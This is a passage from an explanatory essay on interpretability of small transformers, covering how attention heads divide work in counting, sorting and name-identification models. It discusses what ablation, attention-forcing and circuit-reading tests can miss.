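The result also depends on which inputs supply the mean, and Enouen's post doesn't specify them. About 65% of uniformly random inputs contain b, so a mean over such inputs would include about 65% of b's usual contribution. Inputs with b would then lose only about a third of a step, while inputs without b would gain about two thirds, so the errors would tend to fall on the inputs without b. The clean result suggests that the mean came mainly from inputs without the head's letters.

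### What each method can miss

The OV and QK circuits are easiest to read in a one-layer model that uses the same vocabulary for inputs and outputs. The counting model outputs counts rather than letters, so its OV circuits have no diagonal on which a letter could promote itself. Its second-layer heads also read vectors that the first layer has changed, so row c of head 2's OV circuit doesn't show that the head counts a and h when it attends to a c. Finding that from the weights requires multiplying the first layer's OV matrices into the second layer's. Even in a one-layer model, the OV and QK circuits don't show how much attention a token gets in a given input.

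Ablation on chosen tokens measures how much the model depends on the head for those tokens, but not how the head works. Enouen's test would give the same result if head 3 counted c, e, i and j by attending to them directly instead of through a shrinking query. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, and it didn't reveal the suppressing head's effect in the sorting model.

Keeping a single head and removing all the others can be misleading too. Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, trained a one-layer model with 16 heads to decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, with 2s as noise. When they kept one head at a time and zeroed the rest, the model's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, for all but one of the heads. Yet for about half of the heads, a simple linear classifier could pick the right answer from the head's output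 more than 98% of the time. The model's output layer added a strong bias to most heads' contributions, and the biases balanced only when the heads were combined. Zsámboki and colleagues trace these biases to the model's other task, ending the sequence after the answer.

Each successful head in that model attends about equally to the 0s and the 1s and very little to the 2s, so the heads do the same job instead of dividing the tokens between them. Counting alone therefore doesn't make heads specialise by token.

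Researchers can also force a head to attend to a chosen position without changing the rest of the model. When Enouen forced head 2 to attend to the last letter other than b or f, accuracy was 100%, compared with 0.2% when he forced it to attend to the first such letter. Unlike ablation, this test shows where the record of the anchors is. He also forced each first-layer head to pass its assigned letter to ANS, and accuracy again stayed at 100%.

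However, a forced attention pattern may work even if the model doesn't use it. Zsámboki and colleagues removed all attention to the 2s and set the ratio of attention between 0s and 1s by hand. For ratios between 0.1 and 10, the outputs of all heads separated the two answers almost perfectly, even for heads that had failed with their natural attention. A forcing test therefore also requires checking the head's natural attention. Enouen does report that head 2 favours late positions without forcing.

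### The same test for a sorting model

In the sorting model, a single list usually contains answers from both heads' ranges, so the test has to score each prediction separately. In the baseline model, head 1's calculated ranges are 0–4, 19–31 and 46–50. To test head 1, one would replace its output with an average and compare the loss and accuracy before and after, separately for predictions whose right answer is in these ranges and for the rest. One would then do the same for head 2.

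If the heads divide the numbers cleanly, removing head 1 should ruin the first group of predictions and leave the second nearly intact. The first group makes up about 42% of all predictions after a number, based on the frequencies given earlier, so overall accuracy could fall to around 58%. Random failures across the whole vocabulary could produce the same figure, so separate scores for the two groups are needed to tell these cases apart. In a model with copy suppression, removing the suppressing head should have a small effect on all numbers.

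Scoring each of the 51 numbers separately would be better still, because it doesn't assume any ranges. The damage from removing head 1 should then begin and end near the boundaries in the OV heat map. The average should be taken over predictions whose answer lies outside head 1's ranges, for the same reason as in the counting model. Holding the layer-normalisation factor fixed would also help.

The model's wrong answers without head 1 could show which number head 2 attends to, which the heat maps leave open. In the list used earlier, 27 follows 16 and is copied by head 1, while the next number that head 2 copies is 41. If the model predicts 41 once head 1 is removed, head 2 was probably attending to 41. If the probability spreads over many numbers, head 2 was more likely attending to 27, which it barely copies. Forcing head 2 to put all its attention on 27 would test whether it barely copies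 that number, in which case the logit of 27 should hardly rise.

Nobody seems to have published this test for a sorting model. Urdshals and Urdshals report their ablation results only for the whole dataset.

### Two heads that divide the work by function

Heads can add their outputs and specialise without dividing the tokens among themselves. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads on a symbolic version of the "Mary and John" sentences. Each input gives two names and then repeats one of them, and the model has to output the other. With six names, there are only 60 sequences. Every training batch contained all of them, so the model's perfect accuracy doesn't show that it can handle sequences it hasn't seen.

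The first head attends about equally to the first two names, and its output lies closest to the sum of the right and the wrong name. The second head's output lies closest to their difference. In the ideal case, the wrong name cancels:

$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{right}$$

Adhikari notes that the match isn't exact, since the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

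Both heads work on all six names, so removing the second head should leave the model's prediction split between the two names in the input, whichever they are. If the heads had divided the names between them, removing the second head would leave predictions for some names unaffected. This ablation would distinguish the two kinds of division, but Adhikari doesn't report it.

Adhikari describes the second head as attending to the repeated name in third place and to whichever of the first two names occurs only once. In a one-layer model, this can't hold for every pair of names, because the query is always the same and each key depends only on the name and its position. The ratio of attention between the first two names therefore can't change with the third name.

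A simpler mechanism would also work. The first head could raise both names while the second lowers the names it attends to, mainly the repeated one. On average, the second head puts half of its attention on the third name and almost a quarter on each of the first two. With those weights, it would lower the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, about three times as much as the right one.

This would also explain why a model with only one head fails, giving each of the two names a probability of about 50%. A head that raises names can't penalise the repeated one, while one that lowers names would push both of them below the four names that aren't in the input. The second head also seems to need positional information to develop a separate role. Without positional embeddings, the two heads attended to similar places, and accuracy was only about 70%.

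### Where ranges come from

All these models add up their heads' outputs because of their architecture. Groups of tokens appear in the sorting and counting models but not in the other two, so the grouping depends on the task or on how training goes. Among these small models, only the sorting model has contiguous ranges.

Alphabetical order doesn't matter in the counting task, since exchanging c and g throughout the training data would leave the task unchanged. Nothing in the task therefore favours grouping neighbouring letters, and the groups a, d, g, h and c, e, i, j are interleaved. In sorting, attention has to distinguish neighbouring numbers, which makes it useful for one head to copy both.

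In larger language models, heads also divide up other ordered quantities. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies three heads that track how far a sentence is from its target length. One has its largest output fairly early, another becomes active in the middle, and the last peaks near the end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds heads in a character-counting task that specialise in different offsets and together cover the whole range. These heads divide distances rather than tokens, and the countdown heads overlap considerably. The results suggest that heads tend to specialise in neighbouring values of an ordered quantity, but not that they will copy separate parts of a vocabulary.
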